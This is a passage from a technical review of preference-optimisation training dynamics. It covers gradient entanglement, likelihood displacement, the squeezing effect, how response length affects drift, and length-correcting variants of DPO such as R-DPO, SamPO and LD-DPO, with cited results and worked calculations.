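Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact condition for one small step of gradient descent. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the weights, and let $C$ be the learning rate times β times the pair weight. Then

$$\Delta \log \pi^+ \approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi^- \approx C\left(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

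The step along $g_w$ raises the chosen response, but the step away from $g_l$ lowers it to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The margin never shrinks in such a step, so the loss looks healthy in all three possible cases:

| Inner product of the two gradients | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared norms | Rises | Falls |
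| Between them, rejected gradient larger | Falls | Falls further |
| Between them, chosen gradient larger | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product of the two gradients cannot exceed the product of their norms, so the chosen response's log-probability can fall only if the rejected response's gradient has the larger norm. Yuan and colleagues report that it often does. On the Reddit summarisation data, the log-probabilities of both responses tended to fall for Llama-3 8B and rise for Mistral 7B, so the direction depends on the model as well as the data.

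The condition doesn't mention length, but the norms depend on it. Suppose each token's gradient has norm 1 and any two tokens' gradients have a cosine of 0.01, whether they belong to the same response or not. For a chosen response of $N$ tokens and a rejected one of $M$, the change in the chosen log-probability is then

$$\Delta \log \pi^+ \approx C\,N\,\big[1 - 0.01\,(M - N + 1)\big]$$

The probability of the chosen response falls if the rejected one is more than 99 tokens longer, however long both are. That is a gap of about 50 per cent for 200-token summaries but only 1 per cent for 10,000-token traces, where larger gaps must be very common. If the rejected response is 5 per cent longer, the chosen response gains $178C$ for the summaries and loses $40{,}100C$ for the traces.

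If both responses are equally long, the chosen one's probability rises slightly at any length. Greater total length therefore makes the policy more sensitive to a length gap, but does not cause the fall by itself. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that tokens are as similar across the two responses as within each. If the cosine across responses were only 0.005, the rejected trace would have to be about twice as long as the chosen one for the chosen one's probability to fall. The real cosines would have to be measured on traces of this length.

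### One token is enough

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses even as the loss improves. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, the initial SFT stage, or interference between many training examples or tokens. Razin and colleagues removed most of these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers, in which the model says whether it agrees with a statement. They gave three models a brief SFT stage, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of answers.

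The preferred token lost probability in every setting. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell on average from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of it moved to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. The same happened in models that had skipped the SFT stage.

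So a preferred response can lose probability even when it is only one token long. Both tokens follow the same text, so the softmax terms in their gradients cancel, and the loss raises the preferred token's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. If the model could adjust its logits independently, the preferred token would always gain probability, so the softmax does not cause the drop here.

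A language model represents the text so far as a single vector, the hidden embedding. Each token has a vector of the same fixed length, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. Training moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' unembeddings, which also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the difference between them contains little of it and may point towards something unrelated or opposite. Under the simplification that training can adjust every hidden embedding freely, Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability falls faster the more its unembedding aligns with that of the rejected token, and the more the unembeddings of other likely tokens align with the difference.

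For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings at every position:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{N} h^+_k,\; \sum_{k=1}^{M} h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{N} h^+_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen and the rejected response. The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with embeddings in place of gradients, and can be computed in one pass over the data. Razin and colleagues trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs with low, medium and high scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, though it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, were weak predictors of this change.

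This score depends strongly on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, more than 99 per cent of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. If every inner product in the score had the same positive value $s$, the score would be $sN(M-N)$ for a chosen response of $N$ tokens and a rejected one of $M$. It would be zero when the two were equally long and positive when the rejected one was longer. If the rejected response were 5 per cent longer, the score would be 2,000$s$ for a 200-token chosen response and 5 million $s$ for a 10,000-token one. Razin and colleagues observed that high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected response and low-scoring pairs a longer chosen one. Part of the score's success may therefore reflect the length-gap effect.

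A second experiment, with the score normalised for length, suggests that similarity matters as well. It used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of answers the model had written itself. Both answers were refusals in over 70 per cent of the pairs. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, even though refusal was the only training goal. When only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised scores were kept, refusals became more frequent. Two attempts at the same proof might also be similar in this sense, whatever their length.

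### The squeezing effect

Two independently sampled traces soon differ, so the softmax terms cancel at almost no position. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyses what happens when training pushes down the rejected token at a position where the terms don't cancel.

Pushing down a rejected token lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rejected token has about 0.00001. A push of size 1 lowers the rejected token's logit by about 1 and raises the others by 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. After normalisation, the three tokens have probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. The update has more than halved the probabilities of the second and third tokens, although it was aimed only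 at the rejected token, which had almost no probability to lose.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a classifier with a fixed input representation, the pushed token always loses probability and the most likely of the remaining tokens always gains it. The other tokens tend to lose more when the distribution is already concentrated and when the pushed token was already improbable. In a simulation with 50 classes, pushing down one class of a nearly flat distribution spread its probability evenly over the others. When the distribution had several likely classes and the pushed class had a probability of about $10^{-5}$, only the top class rose and all the rest fell, including other likely ones.

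This conflicts with the dispersion that Yan and colleagues describe, in which probability spreads over unseen responses. Both could occur in sequence if repeated penalties first concentrate probability on some responses and then lower those too, leaving it only on outputs that training never penalised. A model with ten outputs is a poor test of this, because each output can gain more probability than it could among 50,000 tokens.

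Experiments on small language models support the squeezing explanation. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of response to the same prompts, including rephrasings and irrelevant answers. During DPO, all of these eventually lost probability. Ren and Sutherland also measured the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The lost probability had moved to the model's most likely continuations, which might explain why heavily trained models sometimes repeat phrases.

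They also tested this explanation by running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that DPO would not push down on improbable text. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to the ordinary model's in 69 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 and 60 per cent of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. The altered SFT stage also used twice as many examples, but extra training alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the model was slightly worse than the ordinary one before DPO.

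The proof covers only the downward push at one position. The upward push on the chosen response can offset it, and Ren and Sutherland leave their interaction to later work. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and adds a score for finding harmful tokens before an update. *SPS* (2026) describes the same squeezing in reinforcement learning, so squeezing is not unique to DPO's sum over tokens.

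Squeezing can happen at any length, but a longer rejected response gives it more places to occur. If a model gives unlikely tokens a combined probability of 1 per cent at each step, its own samples contain about two of them in 200 tokens and 100 in 10,000. When such a sample is the rejected response, training pushes down the probability of all of them unless the pair weight is close to zero. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, argues that the pair weight often shrinks too little, and that easily rejected responses leave a large and noisy gradient. That is plausible for short responses. Long pairs that the model ranks correctly soon have almost no weight, so among long pairs the danger comes mainly from those it still misranks.

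### From one pair to the whole policy

In the same analysis, Ren and Sutherland express how an update on one pair changes the model's prediction at any position of any other response, as a sum over the positions of the training responses. Each term multiplies the push at the training position by a measure of how similarly the weights affect the two positions. They assume that steps are small and that the relative similarities stay fairly stable during training.

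So a longer training response adds more terms to the change in the logits at each of the other positions. If the terms all point the same way, going from 200 to 10,000 tokens makes that change 50 times as large for a given pair weight and learning rate. For small changes, the KL divergence at one token grows with the square of the change in the logits, so it becomes 2,500 times as large. This is the most direct way to get from the first link of the argument to the second. These factors are a worst case, because cancellation between the two responses and Adam's rescaling can both reduce them.

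The length of the responses the model writes matters separately. Suppose drift, whatever its cause, makes one token in 10,000 go wrong. About 2 per cent of 200-token answers would then contain at least one wrong token, compared with 63 per cent of 10,000-token answers. A reasoning model may notice and correct some of these errors, but a model trained only on short pairs could still get worse at long problems in this way.

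Drift can also lower the log-probability of chosen responses without doing any harm. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and colleagues about the average log-ratio between the trained and reference models. Over responses sampled from the reference model, this average equals minus a KL divergence, so it can never be positive. If the chosen responses are typical of those samples, any change to the policy must lower their log-probability on average. The fall equals the divergence, which adds up over tokens, so it is larger for longer responses.

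*MaPPO* goes too far in presenting the decline as inevitable, because chosen responses are the better samples rather than typical ones, and their probability rose in Razin and colleagues' lowest-scoring groups. But the argument does mean that when the total log-probability of a long chosen trace falls by several nats, the change per token may be slight.

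## Measurements of gradients, drift and quality during training

The derivative does not determine how closely the gradients of different tokens align, and the theory tracks changes in probability only in simplified models. The obvious way to measure how gradient size depends on response length would be to stop a DPO run partway, compute the gradient separately for many pairs, and plot its norm against their length. No such measurement seems to have been published. Ordinary training logs are a poor substitute because they record one norm per batch, which mixes the gradients of long and short pairs.

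### Gradient size and β

The closest measurement on DPO itself comes from runs that varied β instead of length. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset, with β between 0.0005 and 0.01. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not rescale the gradient. At the first step, the average gradient size was proportional to β to within about 2 per cent, as expected from the formula when every pair weight is one half.

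A larger gradient at the start did not lead to more drift at the end. Runs with β at 0.01 began with gradients five times as large as runs with β at 0.002, yet finished closer to the reference model, at a KL divergence of 0.54 per token against 0.83. With the smallest β, the model hardly moved at all. Kruzhilov explains this pattern by assuming that a pair stops affecting the model once the derivative of its loss falls below some threshold τ. Write Δ for the difference between the summed log-ratios of the two responses. The derivative with respect to Δ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, so training stops at

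$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the derivative is under the threshold from the start and the model does not change. As β increases above 2τ, the final difference rises to a peak at a β of about 4.6τ and then falls. A sweep over many values of β roughly matched this pattern, with τ near 0.0006 and the peak near 0.0028. The common setting of 0.1 would be far above the peak, where the final difference is falling, although τ depends on the learning rate and the optimiser.

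Length should have much the same effect as β. If both responses have $L$ tokens and every token's log-ratio changes by the same amount, the derivative with respect to the difference per token contains βL wherever the formula above has β. Drift per token should then rise with length, peak and fall. Past the peak, going from 200 to 10,000 tokens adds only log(50)/β to the total difference, or 39 nats with β at 0.1, so the difference per token becomes much smaller. This is a prediction, but it agrees with the earlier finding that the summed loss soon stops changing the model on long pairs it can learn to rank. Pairs that the model keeps misranking never reach the threshold.

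Kruzhilov also found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differed several-fold. The loss depends only on the product of β and Δ, so a small β with a large change to the model can give the same loss as a large β with a small change.

### Gradient noise and length in reinforcement learning

*VL Norm*, a paper from Microsoft and Tsinghua University, measures gradients against response length in online reinforcement learning rather than direct preference optimisation. In this kind of training, the model writes several responses to a question, a program marks them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B write 128 responses to a randomly chosen mathematics question. They computed each response's gradient without dividing by length, then plotted its squared distance from the average gradient against the response's length.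 The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to length. They saw the same pattern for two more questions in the attention weights of the last layer, and for another example in the attention and feed-forward weights of layer 14.

The straight-line growth means that the average correlation between tokens is close to zero. By the earlier formula for adding vectors, a correlation of even 0.01 would bend the line sharply upwards over thousands of tokens.

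There is a mathematical reason to expect this when a model trains on its own samples. Averaged over the tokens that the model might sample at a position, the gradient of the log-probability is exactly zero, because raising one token's probability lowers the others'. Each token's gradient is therefore uncorrelated with all the gradients before it, and the sum grows like a random walk. (In reinforcement learning a score for the whole response multiplies the sum, so the result is only approximate there.)

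DPO meets this condition at its first step if the reference model generated both responses. The norm of a response's gradient would then grow only with the square root of the response's length. If people or other models wrote the responses, the token gradients no longer average to zero, because they share a component that points towards the other writer's habits, and the norm can grow almost in proportion to length. Even with the model's own samples, the condition weakens during training because the dataset stays fixed while the model changes. The first link of the argument therefore looks stronger for off-policy data than for on-policy data, which fits Yan and colleagues' better results with on-policy data.

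Other differences also limit how far the result applies to DPO. In reinforcement learning, a response's gradient is scaled by a factor that comes from its score, whereas DPO's pair weight depends on a margin that grows with length. DPO also subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. The experiment compared responses to the same question, while the noise in a DPO batch comes largely from differences between prompts.

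Evidence that noisy gradients harm training is mixed. *VL Norm* proposes weighting each response's gradient in inverse proportion to its length, then rescaling the weights so that they always add up to the same total. On CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 84.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.1 per cent when the gradients were divided by a constant. Its accuracy also rose more steadily, with a correlation of 0.99 between training time and test score, compared with 0.13 for the constant divisor. On mathematics problems, the same weighting made almost no difference (50.6 per cent against 50.2), although a milder version that reduced the weight of long responses less reached 51.7 per cent. Noise is probably not the whole explanation, because GRPO, a standard method that divides each response's loss by its length, has the same relative noise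 in theory as the new weighting, but its correlation on CountDown was only 0.65.

### A few tokens account for much of the change

The worked examples so far changed every token's log-probability by the same amount or by a modest random amount, but real changes are much less even. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and examined each token's log-ratio. After DPO, most of the log-ratios for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was typically around −10.

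For the other two models, Im and colleagues counted a token as an outlier if its log-probability had fallen by more than 2 nats. Outliers made up 4.9 per cent of tokens for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.8 per cent for OLMo-7B. Their number multiplied by their average fall comes to about 68 per cent of the net fall in both models. This share is high partly because rises and falls among the other tokens cancel. If the log-ratios followed a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the same fraction of tokens at the bottom would still account for about 41 per cent. The measured share is well above that, so the fall is concentrated in the outliers, though less than it would appear from the 68 per cent alone.

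The most frequent outliers were common tokens such as full stops, line breaks and words like "the". In OLMo, they also included 37 instances of the marker that ends a response. A model that has become less likely to stop where the dataset's response stopped will tend to write longer answers, which may be one small cause of the increase in length that others observed after DPO.

With changes this uneven, random drift can produce larger margins than the earlier example suggested. That example assumed a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token and gave a margin of 1.4 for two responses of 10,000 tokens, but the standard deviation measured in Mistral was 1.06. If the changes are uncorrelated and average zero, and β is 0.03, the value Im and colleagues chose for this model, a typical margin is about 0.6 for two responses of 200 tokens and 4.5 for two of 10,000. The pair weights of long pairs could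 then range from roughly 0.01 to 0.99 without any consistent shift across tokens, which supports the claim that long pairs give erratic gradients.

A single token can also have a large effect on the margin. The largest fall in one token's log-probability in OLMo was 57 nats, equal to a shift of 0.01 nats on each of 5,700 tokens. With β at 0.03, this fall changes the margin by 1.7, regardless of the response's length.

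Without the outliers, the average log-probability still fell by about 0.10 nats per token in Mistral and 0.05 in OLMo. A fall of 0.05 would add up to 500 nats over 10,000 tokens. A total that large is unlikely in practice, because the pair weights would saturate much earlier and UltraFeedback's responses are mostly hundreds of tokens long. But the small changes on ordinary tokens add up with length, as the outliers do, so a method that corrects only the outliers would leave the small changes uncorrected.

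Im and colleagues attribute the outliers to improbable tokens dominating the gradient, because the gradient's formula divides by the token's probability. This repeats the mistake in the exploding 1/π argument, since the softmax cancels the small denominator. A simpler explanation is that the same change in a token's logit changes its log-probability more if the token is improbable. Lowering the logit by 3 reduces the log-probability by only 0.17 if the token's probability was 0.99, but by almost 3 if it was 0.001. Improbable tokens can therefore have large log-ratios even when no token had an unusually large gradient.

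### Keeping the total steady

To limit the fall in log-probability, the Apple study adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

Here $\bar\pi(y \mid x)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The penalty is zero when the sum of $\bar\pi$ over the two responses equals its value under the reference model. If both responses have a mean of 0.5 under the reference model, and training lowers these to 0.4 and 0.3, the sum falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and the penalty is 0.127λ. The study used λ between 0.025 and 0.1, so the penalty in this example would be at most 0.013, which is small compared with the initial loss of 0.69.

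Im and colleagues motivate the penalty as a way of conserving probability, so that none of it moves to unseen responses. That argument fails under length normalisation, because two real responses of 200 tokens hold almost none of the model's total probability, and the geometric means of their token probabilities do not add up to a share of it. The penalty is better understood as a limit on how far the probability of a typical token in these responses can drift.

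N-DPO combines this penalty with a length-normalised DPO loss, and N-SimPO adds it to SimPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, N-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's, from 21.7 to 25.0 per cent for Llama, from 23.7 to 25.5 for Mistral and from 9.0 to 9.9 for OLMo. The benchmark results bear more directly on capability loss. Averaged over seven tests of knowledge and common sense, DPO cost Llama 3.3 points relative to the model before preference training, while N-DPO added 3.0. In the other two models, the loss of ability did not follow the fall in log-probability:

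| Model and loss | Average change in log-probability per token | Average benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | −0.30 | −2.8 |
| Mistral, N-DPO | −0.48 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, SimPO | −0.93 | −3.3 |
| Mistral, N-SimPO | −0.81 | −3.4 |
| OLMo, DPO | −0.16 | −1.6 |
| OLMo, N-DPO | −0.38 | +0.7 |
| OLMo, SimPO | −0.06 | −0.7 |
| OLMo, N-SimPO | −0.06 | −4.8 |

N-DPO preserved more ability than DPO, even though it lowered the log-probabilities more in both models and had larger outliers in Mistral. OLMo lost the most ability under N-SimPO, which barely changed the log-probabilities. Likelihood displacement therefore seems a poor gauge of capability loss, although these figures do not measure KL divergence.

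It is also unclear which part of N-DPO helped. In a separate comparison, setting λ to zero, which leaves only the length normalisation, gave AlpacaEval 2 win rates 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than with the penalty. Im and colleagues give no benchmark scores for that comparison. Their selected N-DPO runs also used learning rates about three times those of the DPO runs, which may explain the larger falls.

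### Quality first rises, then falls

Researchers measured how quality changes with distance from the reference model first in reinforcement learning and later in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

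Plotted against KL divergence, the win rate formed a hump. It rose as the models moved away from the reference, then fell as they moved further. Runs with a small β typically did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of their single pass, while their KL divergence kept growing. The 1B model moved furthest and declined almost at once, and the larger models held up better. The same shape appeared with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Anthropic's dialogue data. A formula that earlier work had fitted to reinforcement learning described the win rates well:

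$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted to the data. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ did about as well.

Win rates followed a similar hump as the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, improving at first and dropping only after it had fallen further. This is better evidence than the toy models provide that some displacement is part of successful training.

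Rafailov and colleagues also looked at response length, though they did not vary the length of the training responses. Adding the length penalty of Park and colleagues to the 2.8B runs changed the curve but did not remove the hump, and may have made the decline worse. They also regressed each response's summed log-ratio on its length. Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more in runs that had stayed close to the reference. They suggest that models with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, rely on simple features such as length. However, some relation between log-ratio and length is inevitable, because the average log-ratio over the model's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference, which tends to be larger for longer responses even if the model has learned nothing about length.

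*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) found that quality rose and then fell as models moved away from the reference on four datasets, covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments used T5X models and the IPO loss, which replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared distance from a target margin. They mainly compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh samples from the model. At the same KL divergence, the models trained on fresh samples generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Quality therefore depends on how a model was trained as well as on its distance from the reference. Generating a fixed dataset from a model close to the starting one also improved offline training.

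### Warning signs in the next-token distribution

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signs that a model has been over-optimised. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, and used a separate reward model to compare the results with other systems' answers. Neither a higher likelihood of the chosen responses nor a wider likelihood gap between chosen and rejected ones reliably improved quality, and with DPO and IPO very wide gaps coincided with a decline in quality after about 1,000 steps. Models that kept a high likelihood tended to recall facts better, while those with slightly lower likelihoods gave more varied output and better answers to open-ended prompts.

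Shi and colleagues report that two warning signs reliably accompanied declining quality. The first is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy is high when probability is spread evenly and low when one token has most of it. As the chosen response becomes less likely, entropy at first tends to rise, because the probabilities of its tokens move closer to those of the alternatives. If entropy then starts to fall, the alternatives have become more likely than the chosen tokens and the gap is growing. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the model more likely to pick a token outside them, such as a word in another language.

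The signs correspond roughly to the two places lost probability can go in the theory. Falling entropy fits the squeezing effect, in which the most likely token gains probability, and a shrinking total fits the dispersion that Yan and colleagues described. Both are measured one token at a time, so a developer could compare them between short and long responses, which is not possible with a summed log-ratio. Shi and colleagues did not make that comparison. They allowed sequences of up to 8,192 tokens but did not control length, and they found no obvious relation between the length of the models' outputs and the likelihood of the chosen responses.

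### What the humps leave open about gradients

None of the three 2024 studies varied the length of the training responses while holding other things fixed, so the humps cannot show that long responses cause the drift. They are also weak evidence that large gradients cause it. In the Pythia runs, a smaller β generally led to a larger KL divergence, even though it makes the initial gradient smaller. Those runs used RMSProp, an optimiser that, like Adam, divides out the overall size of the gradient. A small β probably leads to more drift because it keeps the pair weights near one half for longer, so the model continues to receive moderate updates in the same direction. A run could therefore drift well past the peak of the hump without a single unusually large gradient.

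IPO's gradient grows without limit as the margin overshoots the target, whereas DPO's fades once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless found that IPO stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β and that its quality was less prone to decline. A large gradient can reduce drift if it pulls the model back towards a target.

KL divergence and quality may also move together because of something else that changes during training. One candidate is response length. If a model's answers become twice as long, its KL divergence over whole responses roughly doubles, even when the divergence per token stays the same, and a judge may separately dislike the extra text. Another is that very different models can fit the preference data equally well. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of two responses, A and B, where A is preferred in one comparison and B in another. The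 DPO loss is equally low whether the model gives A and B a probability of one half each, or gives them equal but tiny probabilities and the rest to a third response that no one has judged. Training can drift between such solutions with tiny gradients because their loss is the same.

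## Controlled comparisons of losses that correct for length

Comparisons of altered losses come closer to isolating the effect of length than the drift studies do, because the model and training pairs stay the same and only how the loss treats length changes. Most were designed to make answers less wordy, so they report answer lengths and win rates. Several also report scores on benchmarks of abilities the model had before preference training.

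### A price on every token

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue and summarisation data with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as the responses in the data, and smaller values of β gave longer answers. Chosen responses in these datasets are only three or four tokens longer than rejected ones, so the annotators' preference for longer responses can't explain the increase on its own.

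Their correction, R-DPO, subtracts a small amount ρ from the RLHF reward for every token and then repeats DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(m + \rho\,(N - M)\big)\Big]$$

where $m$ is the ordinary margin and $N$ and $M$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The extra term may look like a bonus for length, but it works the other way. If the chosen response is longer, the loss treats the pair as already partly learned, and the pair weight falls. With ρ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73.

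This is a fixed offset, so it counteracts a preference for long answers but does not remove the length-gap effect from the margin, because that effect changes as the log-ratios drift. It also has no effect on pairs of equal length.

Park and colleagues then followed two dialogue runs for two passes through the data. The plain DPO model's answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass. Its win rate peaked at that point, while its answer length and KL divergence kept rising. The R-DPO run improved throughout and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40 per cent of the KL divergence. Much of the difference in KL divergence may come from length. If the KL figures are totals over whole answers, halving the length would halve them, and the divergence per token would be only about a fifth lower than under DPO.

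A value of ρ that suits short responses is far too large for reasoning traces. In the DeepDistill data, the average gap of 2,500 characters is roughly 700 tokens. With ρ at 0.01, a pair whose chosen trace is longer by that much would start with a weight of 0.0009 and have almost no effect on training, while a pair with the opposite gap would start with a weight of 0.9991. A developer would have to shrink ρ roughly in proportion to the typical gap.

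### Equal numbers of tokens

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, changes the sums themselves. Let $k$ be the length of the shorter response. SamPO draws $k$ tokens at random from each response and adds up only their log-ratios:

$$m_{\text{SamPO}} = \beta \sum_{t \in S_w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \; - \; \beta \sum_{t \in S_l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

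$S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sets of sampled positions, and the shorter response keeps all $k$ of its tokens. If $a_w$ and $a_l$ are again the average log-ratios per token, the margin is $\beta k(a_w - a_l)$ on average, with no length-gap term. The gradient also contains $k$ tokens from each response, so any component that all tokens share cancels.

Sampling tokens adds some noise to the margin, and the noise increases with length. Im and colleagues measured a spread of 1.06 nats per token in Mistral's log-ratios. With that spread and their β of 0.03, the margin's standard deviation across draws is about 0.3 when 200 tokens are drawn from 400, and about 1.6 when 5,000 are drawn from 10,000.

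To test the correction, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B, an SFT model, on each subset and on the full dataset. They then averaged its scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, instruction-following, common sense, knowledge and truthfulness. The model averaged 49.7 before preference training.

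| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

The middle row shows a clear drop in capability that depends on how the loss function handles length. Both columns use the same model and pairs, but SamPO avoids the nine-point drop seen under DPO. About two-thirds of that drop comes from IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions. The IFEval score fell from 37.2 to 6.0 under DPO, but only to 33.9 under SamPO. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 40.6 to 34.5 under DPO and rose slightly under SamPO.

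Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to DPO underestimating the rewards of short chosen responses. The bracket in the gradient suggests a second explanation. When the chosen response is always shorter, every pair has more rejected tokens than chosen ones, and any gradient direction the extra tokens share would push the model towards ending its answers early. Some IFEval instructions ask for more than 400 words, and a model that stops early would fail them. Measuring the length of the model's answers would help test this explanation.

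Either way, the length gap caused the damage, and it did so on responses of ordinary chat length. The damage appeared only when the chosen response was shorter. SamPO made almost no difference when the chosen response was always longer, which is the case where Lu and colleagues expect DPO to overestimate rewards.

In the main comparison, on the full dataset, DPO raised the average benchmark score of Tulu2-13B to 52.8 and SamPO raised it to 53.0, so there was no capability loss for SamPO to repair. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6 per cent with SamPO and 15.0 with DPO, and the average answer was 339 tokens long with SamPO and 372 with DPO. SamPO's advantage was larger on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the win rate was 32.0 per cent, compared with 23.2 for DPO, and the benchmark average was 1.4 points higher. Repeating an iterative version of SamPO on the Llama model with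 three random seeds changed its win rate by only about one point, so the advantage on that model is probably not due to chance.

Lu and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with answers capped at 256 tokens. The DPO model's answers averaged 250 tokens, so the cap must have cut most of them off. SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and beat the SFT model's in 83 per cent of comparisons, compared with 74 per cent for DPO's. Answers from their R-DPO run averaged 246 tokens, so its length penalty barely worked, although it had worked for Park and colleagues on the same dataset and model.

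Lu and colleagues also tried a version without random sampling, DPO-SANorm, which averages each response's log-ratio and multiplies both averages by the mean length of the pair, $\bar L$:

$$m_{\text{SANorm}} = \beta \bar L\,(a_w - a_l)$$

DPO-SANorm keeps only the first term of the margin's two-part split, so it removes the length-gap effect but keeps the total-length effect. For Tulu2-13B, it gave a win rate of 14.5 per cent and a benchmark average of 52.4, both slightly below DPO. Its answers were much shorter, at 283 tokens. Removing the gap term may therefore not fully explain why SamPO does better. The two methods also distribute the gradient differently, because SamPO leaves out some tokens of the longer response, while DPO-SANorm keeps them all at reduced weight.

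### Damping or cutting the tail

SamPO treats all positions in the longer response alike. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead keep the first $k$ tokens at full weight and damp the rest. Their method, LD-DPO, replaces the log-probability of a response of length $T$ with

$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \; + \; \alpha \sum_{t=k+1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

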